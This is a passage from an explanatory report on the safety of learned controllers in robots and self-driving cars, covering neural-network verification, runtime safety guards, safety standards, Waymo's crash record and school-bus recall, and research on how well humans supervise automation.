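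| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Undecided |

In the cruise control task, the car starts 79 to 100 m behind another car that brakes. CLIPPER proved that, for 5 s, the gap stays at least 10 m plus the distance the car covers in 1.4 s. OVERTVerify, a tool from 2022, took 111 s to prove this. Counting tasks where the tools could only calculate which states the robot might reach, CLIPPER completed ten of the 12 and CORA, the best of the other tools, completed eight. CORA was much faster on the simple car task and both obstacle tasks.

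The two obstacle tasks differ only in the network, and CLIPPER verified the one with the robustly trained network about eight times faster. Developers can therefore make a controller easier to verify by changing how they train it, without waiting for better verifiers.

These proofs cover much less than a working robot needs. The proof for the simple car assumes that it starts inside a 5 cm square, with its heading known to within about half a degree. The tools check the state only at fixed steps, so a proof with 0.1 s steps doesn't cover the 3 m that a car at 30 m/s travels between checks. No tool could prove or disprove the required property for the spacecraft's network, which has about 68,000 parameters. OpenVLA-OFT, the robot-arm controller that failed when its camera moved, has about 7 billion. Most importantly, every controller in the competition receives the exact state, as if its perception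 were perfect.

### Replacing the camera with a model

Verifying a control loop requires an equation for every part of it, and nobody has one for a camera. The image of a stopped car 20 m ahead depends on the car's paint, the height of the sun and what is behind the car. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a generative model, a network that produces an image from the state s and extra numbers z. These numbers represent everything else that affects the image. The proof then covers every image the model can produce.

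In earlier work, the extra numbers were random noise with no physical meaning, so the verifier had to allow for every value they could take, including many that produce pictures no camera would record. Geng, Li and colleagues removed these numbers in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025), so their model produces one picture per state. They trained it to reproduce the background less exactly than the parts of the image that affect the controller's actions. Safety margins calculated with the older kind of model were 1.9 to 69 times less precise.

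They tested the method on four simulated tasks with 96-by-96-pixel images. In one, a car starting at about 6 m/s has to brake for a stopped vehicle 6 to 8 m ahead, and the strength of its brakes is not known exactly. For 55.55% of the starting states, the verifier still hadn't determined whether the car was safe after 800 s of computing. For balancing a pole on a cart, the undetermined share was 8.18%. The vision part of the system accounted for an average of 67% to 78% of the looseness in the bounds, depending on the task.

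Using one picture per state makes verification easy but leaves out changes in lighting and weather. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) restored some of this variation by using z in their colour model to represent the height of the sun, from the horizon to directly overhead. Their car brakes for an obstacle up to 60 m away from speeds of up to 30 m/s, using images of only 32 by 32 pixels. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to determine whether the car would be safe starting from each one. In 2025, Feiyang Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the cells undecided on a greyscale version of this task, using the older kind of image model.

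| Images and method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale, 2025 method | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale, 2026 method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, 2026 method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the crashes were unavoidable, so their large number is weak evidence about the controller. In about 32% of the area the cells cover, this car's brakes could not prevent a crash even if applied fully from the first instant. The proofs are valuable because they separate these starting states from the ones where the controller always stops in time.

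Computing time is a bigger problem. On the greyscale task, the last 20% of the cells took about 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. On the colour task, nearly all of the undecided cells were ones the verifier hadn't yet attempted, and finishing them could bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours. Those images contain only 3,072 numbers each, while a car's camera records millions of pixels.

Better perception can also make verification harder. Akinwande and colleagues tried several networks for estimating distance from the colour images. The largest had an average error of 0.17 m, compared with 0.38 m for a small convolutional network. But in about ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved only 10 cells safe with the large network and 120 with the small one. A developer who wants a proof may therefore have to use a less accurate network.

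### The gap between the model and the road

All of these proofs are about the image model. Akinwande and colleagues trained and tested their colour model on about 13,000 frames from one simulated town. The proof doesn't cover fog, a dirty lens or a real camera, and they state that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces. Geng and colleagues compared their model with the simulator on a braking task. The car's distance and speed differed by an average of 4.45% of their range when its controller received the model's images instead of the simulator's. They suggest putting a statistical limit on this difference, which would make the certificate probabilistic.

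A proof also needs an exact statement of what must be true. For braking, this is easy, because the distance has to stay above zero. For perception software, the natural requirement would be that it reports a pedestrian in every image that contains one, but nobody can define those images in terms of pixels. Even at 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades of grey, there are about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible images. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) identifies this lack of specifications as the main obstacle to analysing systems with learned perception. Ordinary software engineering relies on specifications too, since a test needs to define the right answer.

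Researchers often prove something weaker instead. They take a photo that a person has labelled and prove that the network's label stays the same if every pixel changes by less than a small amount. This can rule out the flip from pedestrian to road sign that Burton described, but only for that photo and those changes, not for a photo of someone else.

An image model removes the need for this definition. The engineer specifies a pedestrian 20 m ahead and the model generates the pictures, so "pedestrian" means whatever the model draws. If nobody in its training data wore a yellow raincoat, the proof probably doesn't cover people in yellow raincoats, and an engineer couldn't tell from the certificate whether it does.

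### Runtime guards and the Simplex architecture

Engineers can also leave the learned controller unverified and prove properties of a simpler system that monitors it. Lui Sha described the best-known version, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A robot built this way has a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can verify, and a switch between them. The complex controller normally operates the robot, but the simple one takes over when the robot is about to leave the region from which it can still be kept safe by the simple controller. Sha's examples include the Boeing 777, whose newer flight control software had a backup based on the proven control laws of the 747.

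The switch has to act early. The car in the cyclist example needs 32 m to stop from 40 mph, so a guard that waits until the cyclist is 25 m away can't prevent a collision by braking. But a guard that takes over far too early wastes the complex controller's abilities. Novelty detectors can be an extra trigger, but their false alarms would cause unnecessary takeovers.

For cars, the most widely discussed guard is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye proposed in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car assumes the worst. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at b_max. The car behind first accelerates at a_max for its whole response time ρ, then brakes at only b_min. If the rear car's speed is v_r and the front car's is v_f, the smallest safe gap is

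$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\max}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\max}\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (45 mph), with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of up to 3 m/s², and braking between 4 and 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 m before braking and 57.8 m while braking, and the front car covers 25 m, so

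$$d_{\min} = 10.4 + 57.8 - 25 \approx 43 \text{ m}$$

A guard can check this rule many times a second and make the car brake whenever the gap is too short. The calculation takes a few lines of code, which engineers can verify completely, and it works the same way whichever network controls the car.

The guarantee depends on the values assumed. If the road is wet and the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s² while the front car can still brake at 8 m/s², the safe gap grows to 62 m. Assuming the worst case for every value would protect against this, but the gaps would be so large that other drivers would keep moving into them.

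### When the guard has the wrong distance

The rule also depends on accurate measurements of the gap and both speeds. Suppose the true gap is 40 m, but perception software reports 44 m. The guard doesn't intervene, because 44 m is above the 43 m safe gap. If the worst case then happens, the rear car hits the stopped car in front at about 5 m/s (11 mph). If the software instead reports the front car's speed as 22 m/s when it is 20, the calculated safe gap drops to 38 m, and the guard accepts a true gap of 40 m even if the distance reading is correct. If the software misses the front car, the guard has no gap to check. Arkin's ethical governor also depends on accurate perception.

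The simplest remedy is to add a margin for error to the required gap. If the software's reading is never more than 4 m above the true gap, requiring a reading of about 47 m restores the guarantee. If fog raises the possible error to 30 m, the car needs a reading of about 73 m, which may be beyond its sensors' range in that fog. The car can still stay safe by slowing down with the traffic. With both cars at 10 m/s, the rule requires a gap of only 16 m, so a reading of 46 m is enough even with the 30 m margin.

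Control engineers have built similar margins into barrier functions, which are mathematical conditions that keep a system inside a safe region. According to Lin and colleagues, a working barrier function with such a margin may not exist if the possible error is large enough.

Their own method calculates how much perception error a fixed controller can tolerate. One test case is an aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s, using a camera and a neural network to estimate its position on the runway. They measured the network's errors on simulated images, then calculated what would happen if the error were as harmful as possible at every moment. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft provably stays on the runway for 20 s if the errors stay within limits that cover 99.68% of those measured. With limits that cover 99.7%, it could leave the runway. The researchers kept the same perception network and found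 steering settings that tolerate the larger errors.

The proof doesn't cover the remaining 0.32% of errors. If the aircraft took one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one of these. Most of those runs would probably end safely, since one bad estimate does less harm than 20 seconds of the worst possible ones. But bad estimates may come in groups, as the missed detections on motorways did.

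The same method can determine when a robot needs better information. In the rover example, the robot's position error grows by up to 0.1 m along each axis for each second of driving in the dark. Switching on its headlights resets the error to zero but uses a lot of energy. Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover could safely drive from each position without lights. Their rule switches the lights on only when the rover needs them, which is slightly sooner for a less robust learned controller than for the controller it learned from.

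### Correcting the reading before the guard uses it

If perception is good most of the time, a fixed margin is usually larger than necessary. Miao and colleagues instead estimate the possible error from each reading. They record what the perception software reports in known situations, then train a second network to infer which states could have produced a given reading. The controller acts on the most dangerous of those states. If a reading of 44 m could come from any true gap between 40 and 48 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 40 m, and the RSS guard brakes.

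In simulated cruise control with different roads and weather, perception errors made the original system unsafe in 45 scenarios. The correction kept the car safe in 33 of them (73%), and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average. In some of the 12 failures, the true state was outside the set that the second network had estimated. Distribution shift can make that network fail too.

Another approach is to design the controller for a known pattern of errors. In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model perception error as a mix of sudden switches and random noise. They use the model to find controller settings that keep the average squared deviation from the desired position below a limit. This guarantee is weak for rare crashes. If we know only that the average squared deviation is 1 m², the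 chance of being 10 m or more off at a given moment could be as high as 1%.

Distance rules don't cover most household dangers. In *EMBGUARD*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model to judge whether a proposed action is dangerous in the scene shown in an image. Watering a plant, for example, is normally harmless, but not if a power strip is directly below it. The training data was 15,100 pairs of images and actions, including safe actions near hazards so that the guard wouldn't flag everything as dangerous. On 329 real scenes, none of the 11 general-purpose open models they list judged the risk correctly more than half the time. They report that their much smaller guard is competitive with leading commercial models and raises far fewer false alarms.

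The problem with the power strip could not be detected with a distance formula, so a learned guard adds protection. But the guard is itself a network with at least 2 billion parameters, and nobody can verify it. Simplex works because engineers can prove that the simple controller is safe, whereas a learned guard may miss the same hazards as the controller it checks.

### What safety standards require instead of proof

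The main safety standards don't require a developer to prove that a neural network is correct. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise in road vehicles when nothing has broken, such as a camera that works perfectly but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian is another example, since Exponent found no faulty component. Developers who follow the standard look for the situations that make their system dangerous, reduce the risk in each, and keep searching for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. If rare situations are as numerous as Koopman believes, it will be hard to decide when to stop searching.

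Standards for industrial robots are more specific. Under ISO 10218, revised in 2025, a robot can work near people without a fence if it keeps a minimum distance from them and stops when they come closer. The distance calculation resembles the RSS rule. It adds up how far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops, how far the robot moves in that time, and how far a hand could reach before the sensor detects it. It also includes the uncertainty in the measured positions of the person and the robot, which the basic RSS formula leaves out. For example, a person might walk at 1.6 m/s towards a robot arm that is moving towards them at 1 m/s. If the arm reacts in 0.1 s and brakes steadily to a stop in another 0.3 s, the person and the arm cover 0.89 m between them. A sensor error of up to 0.1 m raises the minimum distance to 0.99 m, before any allowance for reach.

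The EU's new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". The wording does not make clear whether this covers a network that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation also requires such a robot to stay within its defined task and area of movement, which a simple guard can enforce even if nobody can verify the network.

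Rules for self-driving cars vary more. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles combine tests, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving, which is five to six times stricter than Lala's figure for human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a safety standard at least as high as that of "careful and competent human drivers", the comparison Koopman wanted for the Santa Monica collision. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. NHTSA can order a recall if driving software turns out to be dangerous, but it doesn't approve the software before manufacturers deploy it.

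UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products whose drafting Koopman led, requires a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the robot is safe enough for a particular use. The evidence can include a proof, along with tests, simulations and crash records, and an independent assessor checks whether the argument is sound. The developer also has to keep checking the argument's assumptions after the robot goes into service. If a safety case for the following car relied on distance errors staying below 4 m, the developer would need to measure those errors on real roads. A single reading 6 m too long would be a reason to revise the argument, even if there had been no crash.

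## Does handing decisions to the machine reduce harm?

A safety case can use crash records as well as proofs, and Waymo's fleet has now driven enough miles for its crash records to be useful. On city streets, its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Researchers know much less about whether a person supervising a machine does better than the machine alone. Experiments since the 1940s suggest that people are bad at watching for rare failures. In Austin, Texas, a Waymo car that had correctly stopped for a school bus drove past it after a remote worker answered the car's query incorrectly.

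### Waymo's crash record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, according to the company's safety page. The page compares the number of crashes they had, whoever was at fault, with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance on the same kinds of street. It covers Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Some of the counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

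| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

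Luck can't explain these differences. There were only three serious crashes, but if the benchmark is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is still about 85% to 99%.

A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), applied the same methods to the fleet's first 56.7 million miles. It also found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections, so that result has held as the mileage has grown almost fivefold.

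### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo builds its human benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and weights each part of a city by its share of the fleet's mileage. The benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, so an error in that city's benchmark would distort the total more than an error anywhere else.

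Reporting is another possible source of bias. Companies have to report every crash with an alleged injury, while people don't report roughly a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo corrects for this by assuming that police records miss 32% of them. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the figures for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those rows than they are.

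The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off airbags have fallen as much as crashes that cause injuries. This is a good reply, but empty trips could still account for a small part of the drop in injuries.

Waymo's cars are also newer than most. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years. Vehicle age therefore explains little of the difference.

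None of the five areas gets much snow, so the results don't show how safely the cars drive in it. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust the benchmark for time of day.

The average driver is also an easier standard to beat than Koopman's careful driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for unimpaired drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. If leaving out impaired and distracted drivers halved the human crash rate, Waymo would still have about 90% fewer serious crashes, but its advantage in injury crashes would shrink from 82% to 64%.

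### An independent count

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written account of each crash that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Only 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads met that standard. They excluded, for example, a crash in which a car scraped its underside while turning into a car park.

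Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these more serious crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. That rate is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, nearly the same as Waymo's own figure.

The two analyses agree less well on individual cities. IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes. The analyses measure different outcomes over different years, so both could be right. If San Francisco's drivers rarely report minor collisions, for instance, the human rate for all police-reported crashes there would be too low. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than the human rate, but TechSpot points out that Waymo was still testing there and had driven few miles.

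Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. Rear-end collisions make up almost half of the fleet's injury crashes. Many of them may therefore be the fault of the driver behind, whose behavior better sensors and planning in the Waymo can't fully control.

Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so no one can do the same calculation for other robotaxi companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 50 reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without the distance driven, those counts don't show whether either fleet is safe.

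Makers of driver-assistance systems often publish crash rates, but Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, argues that these figures mean little without consistent definitions of a crash and of the driving involved. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million on city streets, whether or not the assistance is on. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on freeways but only 40% of their unassisted miles, the assisted rate is 1.2 crashes per million miles and the unassisted rate is 2.2. The system would then appear to prevent 45% of crashes, even though it has no effect on crash risk on either type of road.

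### How much of the benefit comes from sensing

Waymo's record reflects the performance of the whole car, including its sensors, its planner and its compliance with speed limits. An earlier IIHS analysis helps separate their effects. According to AutoMuse's *Self-driving cars still aren’t safe*, driver error was the last failure in more than nine out of ten crashes in a national survey. But IIHS judged that a machine would avoid only about a third of those crashes just by perceiving more accurately and never becoming incapacitated. To prevent the rest, designers would have to program the car to put safety ahead of speed and convenience.

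If that estimate is roughly right for city streets, better perception and constant alertness can't explain an 82% reduction on their own, and much of it must come from the driving decisions Waymo's cars make. The comparison is loose, because the survey covered different roads and the estimate depends on researchers' judgements about why people crashed. But the conclusion fits the Santa Monica collision, where driving a few miles per hour slower would have done more than reacting faster.

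### Has the fleet driven far enough to count deaths?

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out how far a fleet must drive to prove itself in *Driving to Safety* (2016). If cars cause r deaths per mile, the chance of none in n miles is about e^(−rn). To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no deadlier than people, n must be large enough to bring that chance down to 5% when r is the human rate. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles,

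$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

Waymo's fleet had driven 271.3 million miles as of June 2026, just short of the required 275 million, and has almost certainly passed that mark since. However, the 275 million figure assumes that nobody has died, and each death raises the requirement.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
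| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

At least two fatal crashes have involved a driverless Waymo. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then struck and killed him. Neither Waymo appears to have caused the crash. But the death rate for human driving also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong, so a fair comparison has to count these crashes too.

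Waymo has had two deaths in 271.3 million miles, or 0.74 deaths per 100 million miles, which is below the rate for human drivers. This is very weak evidence that Waymo's cars are less deadly, because a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have two deaths or fewer over that distance about 43% of the time. Waymo says the mileage is too small to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't list deaths separately.

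The human figure is also an imperfect comparison because it covers rural highways and freeways as well as city streets. It counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash, so counting every death in a crash that involved a Waymo holds Waymo to a stricter standard. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring a fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. That is 32 times the distance Waymo had driven.

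Serious injuries are more common than deaths, so a difference in their rate can be detected much sooner. The reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also kill fewer people, but it doesn't establish how many fewer.

### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Even a very good average can hide a fault that is dangerous in rare situations. Waymo says no collision resulted from the software defect that made its cars pass stopped school buses, so the defect doesn't show up in the crash figures. If it had seriously injured three children in separate crashes, the fleet would have had six serious crashes instead of three, which is still 90% fewer than human drivers.

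Because the whole fleet runs the same software, one update can remove a fault from every car or introduce it to every car.

Such updates also make it harder to interpret the total mileage. Waymo pools all its software releases, as researchers have long done for features such as automatic braking, and explains that smaller groups would give less statistical power. In release notes for an earlier edition, Waymo (2025) calls the page a "living dataset". It also revises its methods, so part of the difference between editions may come from those revisions.

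Crash counts alone can't quickly show whether a new release has made the cars much worse. The release with the school-bus defect was in wide use for about nine weeks in autumn 2025. NHTSA estimated that the fleet was then driving two million miles a week, so the release covered roughly 18 million miles. At the fleet's usual rate, the expected number of serious crashes over that distance was 0.2. If the release had made serious crashes ten times more likely, the expected number would still have been only two, with a 14% chance of none.

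Where the cars drive also changes. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets, so it excludes the freeway construction zones that its cars drove into. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes.

### Why the cars passed school buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping or slowing down for these buses. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

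Waymo programmed its cars to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", including public buses and school buses. This rule caused no known trouble until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove off to make room.

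The cars had detected the buses, and Waymo says their sensors remained "fully functional" as the cars drove past. One reasonable rule overrode a more important one after a change elsewhere in the software. Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall on 10 December.

Some of the violations were dangerous. One car stopped briefly and then moved while a student was crossing the street, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times. On 20 November, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it had done so or planned to. Waymo refused to stop, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).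 By 1 December, Waymo had received its 20th citation in Austin, after the fix was complete.

The defect does not seem to have been the only cause. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, but the district had already documented 19 violations when it wrote its letter. Waymo may have failed to trace some violations to the defect, or the cars may have had another problem around buses.

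In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman asks what should make a company suspend its fleet when it has proof that its software is breaking traffic laws. He suggests that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars during school-bus hours. Waymo responded by citing its overall record, which includes a fivefold reduction in injury crashes. That record supports keeping the cars on the road in general, but it doesn't show that they had to be near school buses at the two times of day when the fault mattered.

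### The remote worker who answered no

On 12 January 2026, two months after the fix, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus, then passed it on a person's advice. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the sequence of events, mostly from video.

At about 7:55 a.m., the bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street, a road with two through-lanes in each direction and no central barrier. It was daylight, the weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

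Waymo's cars can ask a remote worker for help with an unusual scene. The worker gives information or advice, but the car still does the driving. This car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car overtook it and passed the bus. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Nobody was hurt.

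Six vehicles passed the bus, and only the Waymo stopped before doing so. It did better than the drivers around it until a human worker advised it. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause or explained why the worker answered no. A poor image, a confusing display or haste would each call for a different remedy.

The design of the exchange matters as much as the worker's mistake. The car already had enough evidence to stop, but a one-word answer was enough to override it. This resembles a rule of braking only when two sensors both detect someone, which makes misses more likely. If the car had required its own cameras to confirm that the stop arms had folded, the wrong answer would have done no harm.

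Remote workers can also help after a collision. The NTSB reported that after the Santa Monica collision, another worker in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb.

Violations continued after January. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports one on 25 March. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the fix. Waymo says it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March.

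The fix may have worked as Waymo designed it, removing one reason for a waiting car to move, but on 12 January a remote worker gave a car a different reason. NHTSA is asking about causes as well as the remedy, so its query may show how many of the later incidents involved a remote worker.

### The crew of the USS Vincennes

Arkin uses Iran Air Flight 655 to argue that people distort good information. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official US inquiry, *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). His team could compare the crew's memories with recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system.

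The airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used, while the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats. According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily inside a commercial air route and transmitted a civilian identification code. But an operator on the Vincennes also picked up a military code. That code probably came from an aircraft on the ground at the airport, because the operator had left his equipment set to the airport's distance. Crew members began to call the airliner an F-14 fighter.

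After that, several crew members reported that the aircraft was descending and accelerating towards the ship. Shortly before the captain fired, one gave its altitude as about 7,800 ft when it was above 12,000 ft and still climbing. The ship's large screens didn't show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on small displays to tell whether the aircraft was rising or falling. The captain had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. Fogarty's team concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role.

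The Vincennes crew disbelieved correct data, which is good evidence against relying on better sensors alone but weaker evidence for leaving the decision to a machine. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. Britain's Ministry of Defence, in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the Patriot's software had classified the jet as an incoming missile. The operators, who were trained to react quickly and trust the system, accepted the mistaken classification.

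### How well people watch a reliable machine

The psychologist Norman Mackworth tested radar-style watchkeeping in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move round a clock face in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

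People also become less watchful when a machine has been working well. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simple simulator while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught only about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability kept changing, they caught about 82%. They also did well when watching the gauges was their only job, so the distraction of other tasks was part of the problem.

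Stanton (2020), a human factors expert, draws on another explanation, which he developed with Mark Young. They propose that people's capacity for attention shrinks when a task demands little of them, so a driver with almost nothing to do has less attention available when something goes wrong.

Keeping people's eyes on the road doesn't fully solve this. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo tested 76 drivers on a track. The drivers supervised a car that steered and braked almost perfectly for half an hour, then failed to respond to a stationary car or a large bag ahead. Although they were looking at the obstacle, 21 drivers (28%) hit it. Many had expected the car to deal with it. Victor has since moved to Waymo, which has a commercial interest in removing the driver, but he did this work at Volvo, which sold driver assistance.

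Better monitoring could have prevented the Uber operator in Tempe from looking away from the road for long periods. Crashes like those of Volvo's drivers, who were looking at the road, are harder to prevent.

### How long a takeover takes

Drivers are slow to take back control even when the car gives a clear request. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this in a simulator in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), asking 26 drivers to resume control when there was no emergency. The drivers took from about 2 to 26 seconds. The median was about 4.5 seconds for those who were only watching the road and 6 seconds for those who were reading.

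At 40 mph, a car travels about 80 m in 4.5 seconds, twice the distance to the cyclist in the earlier example, and more than 450 m in 26 seconds. A system that relies on the slowest of these drivers as its backup would have to predict its own failure almost half a minute ahead. But in the Tesla crashes, the warnings often came just before impact.

People react faster in an emergency, but not necessarily well. In *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds decided sooner but checked their mirrors less and braked more. So the time a driver takes to touch the wheel understates the time they need to understand the surrounding traffic.

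This suggests a machine that is only partly trusted could be worse than either a good driver or a good machine. The available crash data isn't yet enough to test that directly. IIHS counted 25 reportable crashes involving Waymos with a specialist supervising, but didn't calculate a crash rate for them. Those specialists are also trained to supervise, unlike most people who buy a car with driver assistance.

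### When a supervisor helps

Whether a supervisor reduces errors depends on how often the machine is wrong. Let m be the share of its decisions that are wrong, c the share of those that the person corrects, and g the share of correct decisions that the person wrongly overturns. If every mistake does the same harm, supervision helps only when

$$g < \frac{mc}{1-m}$$

The table shows the highest tolerable value of g for an excellent supervisor, who catches 90% of the machine's mistakes, and for one who catches only a third, as in the engine-gauge experiment.

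| Machine's wrong decisions | Limit if the person catches 90% | Limit if the person catches a third |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.5% | 8.3% |
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 0.01% | 0.009% | 0.003% |

As the machine improves, its supervisor must be more accurate to prevent more errors than they cause. If a machine makes one mistake in 10,000 decisions, a person who checks them all and catches 90% of the mistakes must wrongly overturn fewer than one in 11,000 correct decisions, and few people could do that for a whole shift.

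The first row is closer to remote assistance, where the car asks for help only when it is uncertain. People can contribute much more in that role, and they don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. By the same reasoning, 1X's plan to let a remote expert supervise its home robots during unfamiliar tasks should work better than having someone watch them all day.

But mistakes rarely do equal harm, as the Austin case shows. Wrongly telling the car that the bus's lights are on makes it wait a little longer, while wrongly telling it that they are off could send it forward when a child may be in the road. A company could let any worker tell a car to stay put, but require a second worker or the car's own cameras to confirm that it is safe to go.
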